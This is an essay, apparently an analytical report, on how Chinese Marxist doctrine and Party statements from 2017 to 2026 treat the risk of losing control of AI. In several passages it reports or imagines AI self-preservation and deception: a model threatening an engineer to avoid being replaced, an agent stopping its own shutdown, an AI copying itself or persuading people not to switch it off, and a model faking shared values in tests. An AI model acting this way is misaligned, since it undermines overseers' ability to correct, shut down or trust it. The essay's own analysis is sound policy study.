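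Some older claims about what AI cannot do have also failed. Xiao argued in 2019 that AI could not surpass people overall because each system has a single function, such as translation or playing Go. General-purpose chatbots have since made that argument obsolete. Yuan's claim that AI cannot make anything new has failed too. Wang Yaqi (2026), in *Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era*, gives the example of a drug for fibrosis (tissue scarring) from Insilico Medicine. AI picked the biological target and generated the molecule, and the drug reached Phase 2 clinical trials.

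Yuan's point about purpose is harder to assess, because "having a purpose" can mean wanting something, as a thirsty person wants water, or acting in a way that reliably leads to some result, as a guided missile does. AI may well lack purposes in the first sense, which is Yuan's, but the usual argument that people could lose control of AI requires only the second kind. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this point in 1960 in a passage Sun and Wang quote. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

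Suppose a company instructs an AI agent to keep its website online whatever happens. If an engineer tries to switch the agent off, the website may go down, so stopping the engineer would help the agent carry out its instructions, even if it doesn't fear death or want power. Sun and Wang mention that Anthropic, an American AI company, reported a model threatening an engineer to avoid being replaced. The report doesn't show that the model wanted anything in the way a person does, but the threat would have been a problem for the engineer either way.

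In *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, objects to the common view that today's AI will develop smoothly into general AI and then superintelligence while remaining a tool. Yang sees breaks in this development. In Yang's account, AI turns from a tool into an agent, then becomes a knower in its own right, with experience that does not come from a human body. Finally, it changes the conditions of human life and may end human existence.

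Yang Qingfeng illustrates the difference between a tool and a superintelligent agent by asking what happens when people want to switch each one off. People don't owe a broken tool an explanation before they throw it away. A superintelligent agent might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or persuade people not to switch it off. On this view, the best outcome would be an AI that treated humanity as its highest end and shut itself down when asked.

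Yang Qingfeng presents all this as philosophical speculation and does not forecast when superintelligence might arrive. The article also offers some reassurances, but they are weak and would be a poor basis for policy. It suggests that people and superintelligence might reach a kind of contract, and that people may have no choice but to trust it unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Still, *Social Sciences in China*, a leading state-run academic journal, printed an article that treats superintelligence as a possible threat to human survival and rejects the idea that it would be only a tool.

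### Ruling without meaning to

If Yuan is right that AI will never have goals of its own, then it cannot rule people in the sense that a king does, by giving orders because he wants something done. But a flood has no goals either, and it can still drive people from their homes. Yuan also moves from the claim that AI cannot rule people to the claim that it cannot destroy them. The second claim needs a separate argument, because a virus can kill people without intending to.

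His own example of AlphaGo shows the difficulty with this argument. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go. If an AI system were competing with people for control of a power grid, its lack of self-awareness would not help them either.

Marx and Engels themselves described people losing control to something without a mind. In *The German Ideology*, they wrote that what people produce can become "an objective power above us, eluding our control, thwarting our expectations". Lan applies this line to technology under private property, but Marx and Engels were writing about the division of labour. Their original point perhaps counts even more strongly against the idea that only something with goals can dominate people. A market crash can ruin people who have done nothing unusual, even though nobody designed it and the market has no goals.

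A defender of the tool argument could answer that Marx always finds human beings behind the machine. Xiao quotes his remark that the automatic factory acquires consciousness and will in the person of the capitalist. But Marx also called value under capitalism an "automatic subject". Chen builds on that phrase to argue that society's general knowledge exists independently of people once they have built it into automatic machinery, and that intellect does not belong exclusively to humans. Chen makes this argument within a critique of capitalism, but anyone who accepts it can no longer treat AI as a passive extension of its owner.

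Sun and Wang, who work at Southeast University in Nanjing, describe a slower way of losing control. AI developers use the term "value alignment" for making a system act in accordance with human values. "Reverse value alignment" is what Sun and Wang call the opposite process, in which people begin to adapt their values to the machine's. They describe three stages:

- **Value deception.** A model appears to share human values in tests when it doesn't, or a company advertises an untested product as ethical.
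- **Transfer of sovereignty.** People rely on AI for moral guidance and learn to phrase their thoughts in ways that suit it.
- **Reverse colonisation.** Society favours whatever AI can calculate and neglects the rest.

None of the stages requires an AI that wants to rule. Sun and Wang say that AI need not even initiate the last stage, because people bring it about themselves in their hurry to master the technology. They compare the process to Hegel's story of the master who comes to depend on his slave. The human remains the master in name while the AI makes more and more of the decisions.

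Sun and Wang offer little evidence for the later stages. People have always adapted to their tools, and someone who learns to write clear instructions for a chatbot has not surrendered their values to it. Their remedy is also debatable. They want people to treat AI, at least in theory, as a second subject alongside humanity, which might make it harder to insist on switching it off. But they would also limit each system's lifespan, abilities, computing resources and social influence, which could be useful even to someone who thinks AI is just a tool. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which had published Yuan's five years earlier.

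### Would public ownership make AI obey?

Ownership affects some of the harms on Yuan's list. A company that answers to shareholders may dismiss workers as soon as AI becomes cheaper, while a public owner could keep them employed on shorter hours at the same pay and decline to sell their personal data. Marx's distinction between the machine and its capitalist application is useful for understanding these harms because they depend on what the owner wants.

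The distinction is much less helpful when an AI system does something its owner doesn't want. If developers have accidentally trained a model to deceive them, the state would face the same technical problem if it bought the company. State ownership did not prevent the Chernobyl reactor from exploding in 1986. Xiao blames serious machine accidents on human management, not on the machine. That may be true, but people who worry about losing control of AI are afraid of exactly this kind of management failure.

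Public ownership might still help indirectly. An owner under less pressure to make a profit could test a system for longer before releasing it, or decide not to build it. But governments face pressure too, as China's adoption targets and fear of falling behind show. A state laboratory with a deadline and a foreign rival could cut the same corners as a private one.

It is also unclear whether China's AI industry is under socialist ownership. Tencent and DeepSeek are private-sector companies. Wang's 2021 article discusses a case in which Tencent sued another company for copying an article that Tencent's AI had written. A Shenzhen court ruled for Tencent in January 2020, and Wang reads the judgment as confirming the exclusive rights of the program's owner. Lan answers this kind of difficulty by saying that socialism with Chinese characteristics "harnesses" private capital through supervision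 and institutional guidance. If so, safety depends on how good the supervision is, and capitalist governments can also supervise companies.

Even if the argument is correct, China is also less safe than Yuan suggests. He concedes that capitalist countries could use AI weapons in a war that destroys humanity. Chinese socialism would not protect China from such a war. Wang's 2021 article says that humanity as a whole must move to socialism to remove the threat AI poses to its existence. Until that happens, a Chinese Marxist who accepts the argument has good reason to worry about AI built abroad, and perhaps to want an agreement with the capitalist governments that control it.

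Wang Yaqi, who teaches Marxism at a medical university in Shandong, comes close to admitting that ownership is not enough. She says nobody can derive the properties of AI directly from Marx's account of machinery, because the machines he knew had almost nothing to do with mental activity. She imagines an AI that begins to reflect on itself while carrying out human instructions and ends up controlling people, and she calls this the greatest threat from AI. A few pages later she returns to the familiar conclusion that the root of the problem is the social system, not the technology.

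Wang Yaqi's practical proposals don't depend on that conclusion. She wants developers to build legal and ethical requirements into AI from the start, and governments to stop any AI that poses unacceptable risks. Lan also calls on China to strengthen its "ability to control AI" and to set limits on research and development. Neither Wang nor Lan relies on public ownership alone to control AI, and non-Marxists could support the same measures.

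## The view that the doctrine has a place for catastrophic risk

Lan and Wang Yaqi called for limits on AI without leaving Marxism, and they could have gone further using the Party's own vocabulary. Besides its teaching on progress, the Party teaches officials to expect disaster, plan for the worst and distrust a long run of good luck. In 2020 the Party's institute for history and literature published a book of 404 passages by Xi on risks and emergencies, taken from more than 180 speeches and documents of the previous eight years. Yang Xiujun, who called AI the "ox's nose" of the new productive forces, also found a deep "awareness of danger" (*youhuan yishi*) in Xi's statements on AI.

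On this view, Xi has already told every official to look out for dangers as great as losing control of AI. An official who fears that outcome can therefore raise it without questioning the value of technology or citing foreign philosophers.

### Contradiction, security and the worst case

Marxists call the relationship between two sides of one thing a "contradiction" when the sides depend on each other but also conflict, as employers and workers do in a factory. Mao made the idea central to Chinese Marxism in his 1937 essay *On Contradiction*. If AI has two such sides, an official can call it both the leading productive force of the age and a grave danger without seeming inconsistent to listeners trained in Marxism.

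In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion article for the website of the state-run newspaper Huanqiu, Zhang called AI a double-edged sword and credited Xi with a "dialectical" account of its double nature. Zhang's list of dangers begins with biased algorithms and the misuse of data, and ends with loss of control of AI. In a 2024 symposium on whether China needs an AI law, Yang Jianjun and colleagues described safety and development as "dialectically unified" and wanted the law to give them equal weight.

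Xi's "holistic national security concept" of April 2014 made room for catastrophic risks in security policy. He extended national security beyond military and intelligence matters to eleven fields, including the economy, ecology, nuclear safety, and science and technology. He called the people's security its purpose and political security, meaning above all the Party's hold on power, its foundation. In January 2021, according to Hunan Daily (2021), he told provincial leaders to treat political security, the people's security and the national interest as an "organic" unity. An AI system that nobody could control would threaten all three, even if they can conflict, as critics of the Party would say. An official who cared only about keeping the Party in power would therefore still have a reason to worry about it.

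The doctrine also includes a method called "bottom-line thinking" (*dixian siwei*), in which the bottom line is the worst outcome a government could accept. Officials are supposed to work out how badly things could go, prepare for that, and then try for something better. The idea comes at least as much from Chinese statecraft as from Marx. Chongqing Daily (2021) quotes Xi explaining it with a classical saying that those who are safe should not forget danger and those who survive should not forget ruin.

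Xi gave his fullest lecture on the subject on 21 January 2019 at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders, and the entire Politburo Standing Committee attended. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, he warned them about "black swans" (rare shocks that nobody foresees) and "gray rhinos" (large, visible dangers that people ignore). He covered seven fields of risk, including politics, ideology, the economy and the Party itself, and made prevention a political duty of officials at every level.

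In the speech, Xi mentioned AI under science and technology. He wanted faster legislation and a system to monitor dangers and give early warning of them in areas "such as artificial intelligence, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving", drones and service robots. This is one sentence in a paragraph of six, and the others are mostly about making Chinese research more productive, for example by ending the duplication of resources and reorganising laboratories. For Xi, security in science mainly meant that China should have more science. Nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that he was thinking of machines escaping control.

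### An AI Chernobyl

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the same school, later applied the method to a much more alarming problem: how China could avoid an AI "Chernobyl" (*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, 2025). In his worst case, AI escapes human control, and society's values, technology and public order collapse together. He argued that planners should treat such an outcome as certain rather than as a statistical improbability.

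That rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency cut-off for a data centre costs 1 billion yuan, and that without it there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 500 billion. The expected loss is only 0.5 billion, so a planner using cost-benefit analysis wouldn't buy the cut-off, but one who follows Weng would.

Weng proposed some drastic safeguards. Critical AI systems would have physical cut-offs that don't depend on their software, and developers would be liable for life for extreme accidents. Companies would pay a deposit on robots in proportion to the greatest damage the robots could do. If any country detected an extreme danger, regulators could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until they had assessed them. He also suggested that some people should live entirely apart from AI, so that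 it could never learn how they think. He took the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, and admitted that it sounds like science fiction.

Hardly anything published in the West goes further than this article, which a student at the Party's own academy wrote with support from a national research fund and published in the journal *China Soft Science*. The article proves nothing about what the leadership believes, but it shows that a writer can extend an official phrase of Xi's to cover catastrophe without apparent difficulty.

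Weng uses bottom-line thinking to plan for a disaster, but his reasons for thinking AI might cause one come mostly from other writers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI that improves itself faster than people can control it, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens on the dark side of modernity. An official who accepted Yuan's argument that machines cannot rule people could practise bottom-line thinking without ever counting loss of control among the risks.

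The method also doesn't help when preparing for one worst case makes another more likely. A government that slows AI down to avoid a disaster like Chernobyl may increase the chance of another century of humiliation, which Chinese leaders also regard as a disaster. If planners treat both as certain, they still can't choose between them without comparing probabilities.

### How the formula reached AI

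The phrase "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*) is meant to cover both growth and danger. In his report to the 2017 Party congress, Xi called this coordination, together with staying alert to danger in good times, a major principle of how the Party governs. In 2023 the leadership began to apply the same pairing to AI.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo concluded at its quarterly meeting on the economy that China should pay attention to developing artificial general intelligence but also "take risk prevention into account", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, took this as a sign of new interest in general AI at the highest level, since the 2017 plan and later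 documents had rarely mentioned it.

The leaders mentioned risk briefly in a statement about the economy and didn't say which risk they meant. The Chinese term for general AI doesn't clarify this, because it can mean either a general-purpose chatbot or a machine that matches people at everything. The wording would also fit a censor's concern about ChatGPT's answers on Tiananmen.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023, was more definite. It is a short statement of China's principles for international governance, one of which is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that an advisory committee had used almost the same words in 2021, but now they had the backing of the top leadership. A few weeks later, China sent a vice minister of science to the AI Safety Summit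 in Britain and signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced systems.

Sheehan was cautious about reading much into this. The declaration required nothing new of its signatories, and Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making. The Initiative was also written for foreigners, so its promise that AI will stay under human control is a weaker sign of concern than an instruction to Chinese ministries would be.

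### Between biosecurity and cybersecurity

That instruction came in July 2024, in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* identifies four mentions of AI in the decision, which has some fifty pages and 300 reforms. The first lists AI among strategic industries, the second concerns the management of generative AI, and the third is about international cooperation. In the fourth, which is a single clause in Chinese, the Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

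Analysts have paid much attention to the clause because of its position. The Central Committee put the sentence on generative AI in a passage about cyberspace and public opinion, where a reader would expect censorship, but it put AI safety in the part on national security, under "public security governance", after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had in mind large threats to the public, comparable to epidemics and industrial disasters, and definitely not what chatbots say. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he added that some official explanations used terms previously used for major industrial accidents.

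The position also matters in practice. Ministries that deal with floods, epidemics and chemical plants are used to monitoring hazards, rehearsing emergencies and recording deaths. If AI belongs with those hazards, officials can ask what an AI emergency would look like and who would respond to it, questions a censor has no reason to ask.

Sheehan's reading is more persuasive about what the clause excludes than about what it includes. The first half of the same sentence is about strengthening the cybersecurity system, so a reader could take AI safety to mean protecting AI systems from hackers rather than preventing loss of control. Official explanations didn't settle the meaning. According to Sheehan, one that accompanied the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer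 to loss of control by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

### "Extensive growth at the expense of safety"

The most quoted sentence, from the official study guide to the decision, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, tells China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quoted it and relayed a report that Xi had edited the guide himself. Two publishing houses compiled the guide, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers.

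The sentence is less dramatic in Chinese than in English, where it sounds like a decision to put safety first. The Economist's "uninhibited growth" translates *cufang zengzhang*, a standard term in Chinese economics that others translate as "extensive growth". It means growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital, often wastefully, rather than from using them better. Party economists have opposed it for decades. Its opposite is "high-quality development", and the sentence appears in an argument that China must regulate AI to achieve such development, with AI as an "important engine" of it.

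So the compilers were telling officials to give up a kind of growth that the Party already disapproved of, not to give up growth in general for safety. A sceptic could say that the compilers had applied a stock phrase about steel mills to AI.

The surrounding lines are too specific to dismiss. The compilers tell officials to learn from the human habit of "development first, governance later", and to recognise that a disruptive technology like AI may carry "unpredictable security risks". They ask for forward-looking prevention and an assessment of the possible gaps in each "disruptive innovation". People don't usually discuss conventional industries such as steel in these terms. Trigger-based regulation, which the Five-Year Plan adopted in 2026, relies much more on waiting for a concrete problem.

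But even here the compilers avoid choosing between development and governance. Their alternative to "development first, governance later" is "development and governance at the same time". They also don't say what officials should do if an assessment finds a gap that nobody knows how to close. The item on AI is one of about a hundred in a book that also covers social credit, supply chains and military reform.

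### One paragraph in six

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, the first since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises Xi's speech in six paragraphs, one of them about risk. There he said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for better laws and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

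ChinaTalk thought this might be the strongest statement on AI safety Xi had made up to then. It also noted that the statement resembled papers that China's new counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes had circulated at a summit in Paris shortly before. If the resemblance isn't a coincidence, specialists' language reached Xi within months.

The other five paragraphs cover AI's strategic importance, chips and software, data and industry, government support, and cooperation with other countries. Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI. In the same speech, he also used the idea of control in two ways. He said AI must be "controllable", and China's chips and basic software must be "autonomously controllable", which means no foreign government can cut off the supply.

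At a meeting on the economy earlier that day, the Politburo did use the phrase "bottom-line thinking". According to Xinhua, the leaders wanted officials to apply it to external shocks and to have contingency plans ready. They also told officials to speed up the "AI Plus" programme. The worst case that the leadership officially named on 25 April 2025 was therefore economic, and faster adoption of AI was part of the response.

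### Which side gives way

A speech that is mostly about growth can still contain a serious warning, so the emphasis on growth doesn't prove that the leaders take loss of control lightly. A better test is whether any official text states what should happen when development and safety conflict.

The study guide comes closest, with the limits already described. The plenum decision only lists development and security as one of five relationships that officials must "properly handle", alongside efficiency and fairness, and vitality and order. In July 2024, according to The Economist, the official responsible for drafting a national AI law warned against giving priority to either safety or expediency. The law dropped off that year's agenda, and The Economist blamed disagreement between ministries over this question.

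Where officials have ranked development and security, they have tended to favour development. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, wrote in 2024 that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security. Sheehan often hears policy advisers use another version of the old slogan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Strictly speaking, both versions make development a part of security rather than putting it above security, so anyone who asks for a slower pace in the name of security seems to be contradicting themselves.

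Some researchers justify safety measures by arguing that they help development. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) argues that the oversight system the plenum promised is both a necessary response to risk and a way to release new sources of growth. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, wrote in January 2026 that the AI industry could only develop sustainably with a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel". Safety often does help the industry grow. Hospitals, for example, won't buy a diagnostic system they don't trust. But the argument supports only precautions that pay for themselves, so it wouldn't justify stopping a profitable training run because the model might be dangerous.

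Marxist theory doesn't require this vagueness. Mao held that one side of a contradiction always dominates at a given time, and that the two sides can change places. The Party follows him when it describes Chinese society as a whole. Since 2017 it has defined the country's "principal contradiction" as the one between people's need for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development". The leadership could say which side dominates in AI, but it hasn't done so in any of these texts.

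### What vagueness is good for

One reply is that the vagueness is useful. An official who calls for coordinating development and security is repeating Xi and can then talk mostly about security, whereas saying that safety matters more than growth would challenge the Party's first task. Zhang's opinion article, for example, praises AI's contribution to growth at some length before it discusses loss of control, which protects Zhang from accusations of disloyalty.

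The texts from 2023 to 2025 give this reply some support. In April 2023 the Politburo mentioned only "risk prevention". In July 2024 the Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety and placed it among public emergencies, and by April 2025 Xi was calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July 2026 he explicitly mentioned loss of control. The warnings became much more specific, and no one had to announce that the doctrine had changed or admit that it had been wrong. A stricter formula might have kept the subject out, since the leadership would probably have ranked growth first in 2023.

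But anyone can use the same phrase for political cover, whether the science minister asking for speed or a safety researcher asking for caution. The Economist reported that most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk, so even an official who stressed the security half of the formula might be arguing for faster development. A provincial official who has to get AI agents into nine-tenths of the economy by 2030 can't learn from the phrase when to stop.

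In practice, the leadership decides how much weight to give growth and control, and it can change its mind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the balance between the two has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how advanced the leaders thought China's technology was and how the economy was doing. After ChatGPT appeared, the leaders felt behind and put economic stimulus first. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made them more confident. Singer and Sheehan report that the leaders then promised better AI laws, though they also encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster. If this pattern holds, another American breakthrough would make the leaders less inclined to caution, even though more powerful systems would make caution more necessary.

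## The view that ideology decides little

If China's leaders adjust the balance between growth and control whenever their circumstances change, those circumstances may explain the policy without reference to Marxism. Chinese officials have to justify their decisions in the Party's vocabulary whatever their reasons, so a Marxist sentence in an AI plan is weak evidence of why anyone wrote the plan. On this view, how much the leaders worry about losing control of AI depends on how good China's models are, what China wants from other countries and how badly its economy needs the technology.

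### One doctrine, opposite policies

Officials have followed very different AI policies under the same doctrine. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and little regulation. Between 2020 and late 2022, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry. The leaders thought China could withstand the damage to these businesses. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI.

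ChatGPT showed that it hadn't, just as the economy was slowing. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In April 2023 the CAC had proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' answers, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules in July were still burdensome but much easier to comply with, although the Party's theory of history hadn't changed since April.

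A government with a weak economy or a feared rival would want AI whether or not it was Marxist. In September 2026, after American AI executives called for slower development, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Johnson argued that his country would fall behind without relying on the memory of a century of humiliation or on a theory of productive forces.

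Many educated Chinese people don't seem to take the doctrine very seriously either. The economics professor who told Varoufakis that most colleagues pay lip service to Marxism added that "only a tiny minority take Marx seriously". Varoufakis writes in Pearls and Irritations that leading Chinese universities had adopted mainstream Western textbooks. But the professor said this two years before Varoufakis wrote the article, and Varoufakis thinks AI has since given Marxist economists a "mighty boost". Economists also don't run the ministries that regulate AI.

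The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China*, an analysis of surveys, finds that interest in ideology has generally declined in Chinese society. It also describes a study of 1,300 cadres in Anhui province, of whom 67% visited government-sponsored websites for information about politics and policy. Most also relied on state television and on Party newspapers and journals. These officials evidently keep up with the Party line, but anyone hoping for promotion would, so their habits don't show whether they believe it.

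### Catching up with the frontier

Lu, who noticed that Xi had moved safety up from the end of his remarks, explains the change in DigiChina's forum without mentioning Marxism. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision makers saw safety as a distant and low priority for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. They thought regulating applications was enough, and existential risk seemed less imminent to them than to some Western researchers. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, the leaders talk about safety more.

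A country that is behind in AI could be less concerned about losing control of it, for two reasons. It can't lose control of a system it can't build, so the danger seems to be someone else's. Caution also hurts it more than it would hurt a leading country, because every delay widens the gap.

By the summer of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese AI was small. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model just before Xi's Shanghai speech. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked behind only two of Anthropic's Claude models on the Vals Index, which compares AI models. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which American companies still have a narrow lead.

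Lu's account explains the early warnings less well. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan dates public concern about frontier AI among China's elite scientists and policy advisers to around 2020, long before DeepSeek. China's leaders began to mention the risks of general AI in April 2023, when ChatGPT had just convinced them that China was behind. That timing counts against a reply Lu could make, that the gap stopped the earlier concern from reaching the leadership.

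That date is easier to explain if China's leaders were reacting to how powerful AI had become anywhere, rather than to China's place in the race. An American model that escaped its developers could do damage in China too, so an official in Beijing can reasonably fear one. If this explanation is right, another American breakthrough should make China's leaders more worried, whereas the gap account predicts that it would make them less worried.

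### What safety language can win abroad

Lu also gives a diplomatic reason for the change. In 2025, more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed the Call for AI Red Lines, which urged the United Nations to set binding limits on AI. A government that wants to lead the world in AI has an incentive to show such people that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether Beijing's shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

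The clearest example of China's wish to lead is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At the Shanghai conference in July 2025 where China proposed the organization, Premier Li Qiang also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, Xi welcomed the organization and spoke of loss of control in the same speech. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, the world's developing countries.

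Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out.

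China could gain a good deal from this. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), expects WAICO to bring China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, list Xi's offers in Shanghai, including 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries over five years and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

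Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which makes the diplomatic explanation more plausible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it, and the developer can't take it back. A leader thinking only about loss of control would probably hesitate to promote open-source AI, unlike one who wanted the world to depend on Chinese models.

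Still, WAICO doesn't explain why Xi would choose to talk about loss of control in particular. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users and supporting the UN. The founding agreement does aim for "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, but Blablová finds that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to states that lack them. A government that joins for training and cheap models has little need for a warning about losing control of AI. The warning was more likely to impress António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who was in the audience, or people like those who signed the Red Lines call.

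Concern for regime security could also be a cause. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to this concern. Another cause could be distrust of American warnings, which Qi's experts consider a cover for containing China.

### What the dates rule out

These explanations lead to different predictions about when leaders will talk about the dangers of AI, and to whom. If the doctrine makes it hard to voice a fear of losing control of AI, leaders should rarely mention that fear, least of all to their own officials, and should mention it less as AI becomes more important to growth. If the doctrine allows for the fear, it should appear in domestic documents, in the Party's own security vocabulary, once someone has noticed the danger.

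Under Lu's gap account, Chinese leaders would stay silent about the risk while China is behind and voice concern once it catches up, whatever the audience. Under the diplomatic account, they would direct their warnings at foreigners, especially around summits and the launch of new institutions. If their statements depend on the economy, they would sound relaxed about AI when growth is weak.

In the table below, the last column follows Singer and Sheehan up to 2025 and Lu after that.

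| Date | Statement | Main audience | How leaders saw China's position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council requires "controllable" AI | Ministries and industry | Behind |
| 2021 | Advisory committee wants humans to keep control | Researchers and companies | Largely caught up |
| April 2023 | Politburo mentions general AI and risk prevention together | Officials | Behind, after ChatGPT |
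| October 2023 | Xi's initiative wants AI always under human control | Foreign governments | Behind |
| July 2024 | Central Committee promises oversight of AI safety | Officials | Behind but gaining |
| April 2025 | Xi calls for early warning and emergency response | Politburo | At the frontier, after DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Xi raises loss of control of future technologies in general | Politburo | Near the frontier |
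| July 2026 | Xi raises loss of control of AI | Foreign guests and the Chinese public | Near the frontier |

The doctrine hardly changed between 2017 and 2026. In both years the Party taught that AI would drive national rejuvenation and that officials must coordinate development and security. A doctrine that stayed the same can't explain on its own why Xi's first known public warning about losing control of AI came in 2026.

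The main change in the doctrine is further evidence against the view that it discourages fear of AI. When Xi introduced the concept of "new quality productive forces" in 2023, AI became more important to the Party's account of progress. If the doctrine discouraged fear, warnings about AI should then have become rarer, but they became more frequent and more specific.

None of the rival explanations fits every row either. The gap account fits the last three, but it can't easily explain why the Politburo, Xi and the Central Committee all issued warnings between April 2023 and July 2024, when they thought China was behind. Diplomacy explains the entries for October 2023, a few weeks before the AI summit in Britain, and July 2026. It explains the Central Committee's instruction of July 2024 much less well, because the Committee placed it among rules for epidemics and food safety, where few foreign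 governments would look. The economic explanation has trouble with the timing, since growth was weak for most of the period in which the warnings multiplied. Economic weakness does explain why regulators softened the rules for chatbots in 2023, so it may affect what the state does about AI more than what its leaders say.

The power of AI seems to best explain when the warnings began, since the first came five months after the release of ChatGPT. China's progress may explain why Xi took up the subject in person, and diplomacy may explain why he chose Shanghai. But this account was fitted to eight dates after the fact. Since early 2025, AI has become more powerful, Chinese models have improved and Beijing has been building WAICO, so the most recent warnings don't help distinguish between these causes. If China fell behind again and its leaders kept up the warnings at home, that would be more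 informative.

### Does ideology ever cause policy?

Rudd thinks analysts who believe doctrine has little effect on policy are badly wrong about Xi. He argues in Foreign Affairs that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around", and that Xi does not devise theories to justify decisions the Party made for practical reasons. He cites a leaked 2013 speech in which Xi told propaganda officials that a regime's disintegration often begins in the realm of ideology. Campaigns to purge and re-educate the Party followed.

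Rudd's most familiar evidence is that Xi's wording tends to change before his policies do. This makes Party texts useful for predicting policies, but it doesn't show that the ideas cause them. Xi could choose a policy for purely practical reasons, announce it in Marxist language so that officials comply, and then carry it out.

Harmful mistakes are better evidence that ideology matters, because a leader who used it only as a cover would drop it when it did too much harm. Rudd gives an example from the 1950s, when Mao thought it dialectically inevitable that the United States would attack China to destroy the revolution. No such attack came, and Rudd thinks that without this belief, relations with Washington could have begun to thaw a decade earlier. If he is right, the theory changed Mao's decisions for the worse.

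The evidence on Xi is mixed. Neil Thomas, in *The red thread*, a review of Rudd's book on Xi, agrees that changes in Xi's language often come before new policies, but observes that Party texts did not reflect the end of the zero-Covid policy until after it had happened. Xi's decision to keep up the lockdowns through most of 2022, at enormous cost to business, looks dogmatic, but he gave way after thousands of people protested in several cities. Thomas also reports the opposing view of the scholars Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, who think Xi uses Marxism more to express his politics than to decide their content.

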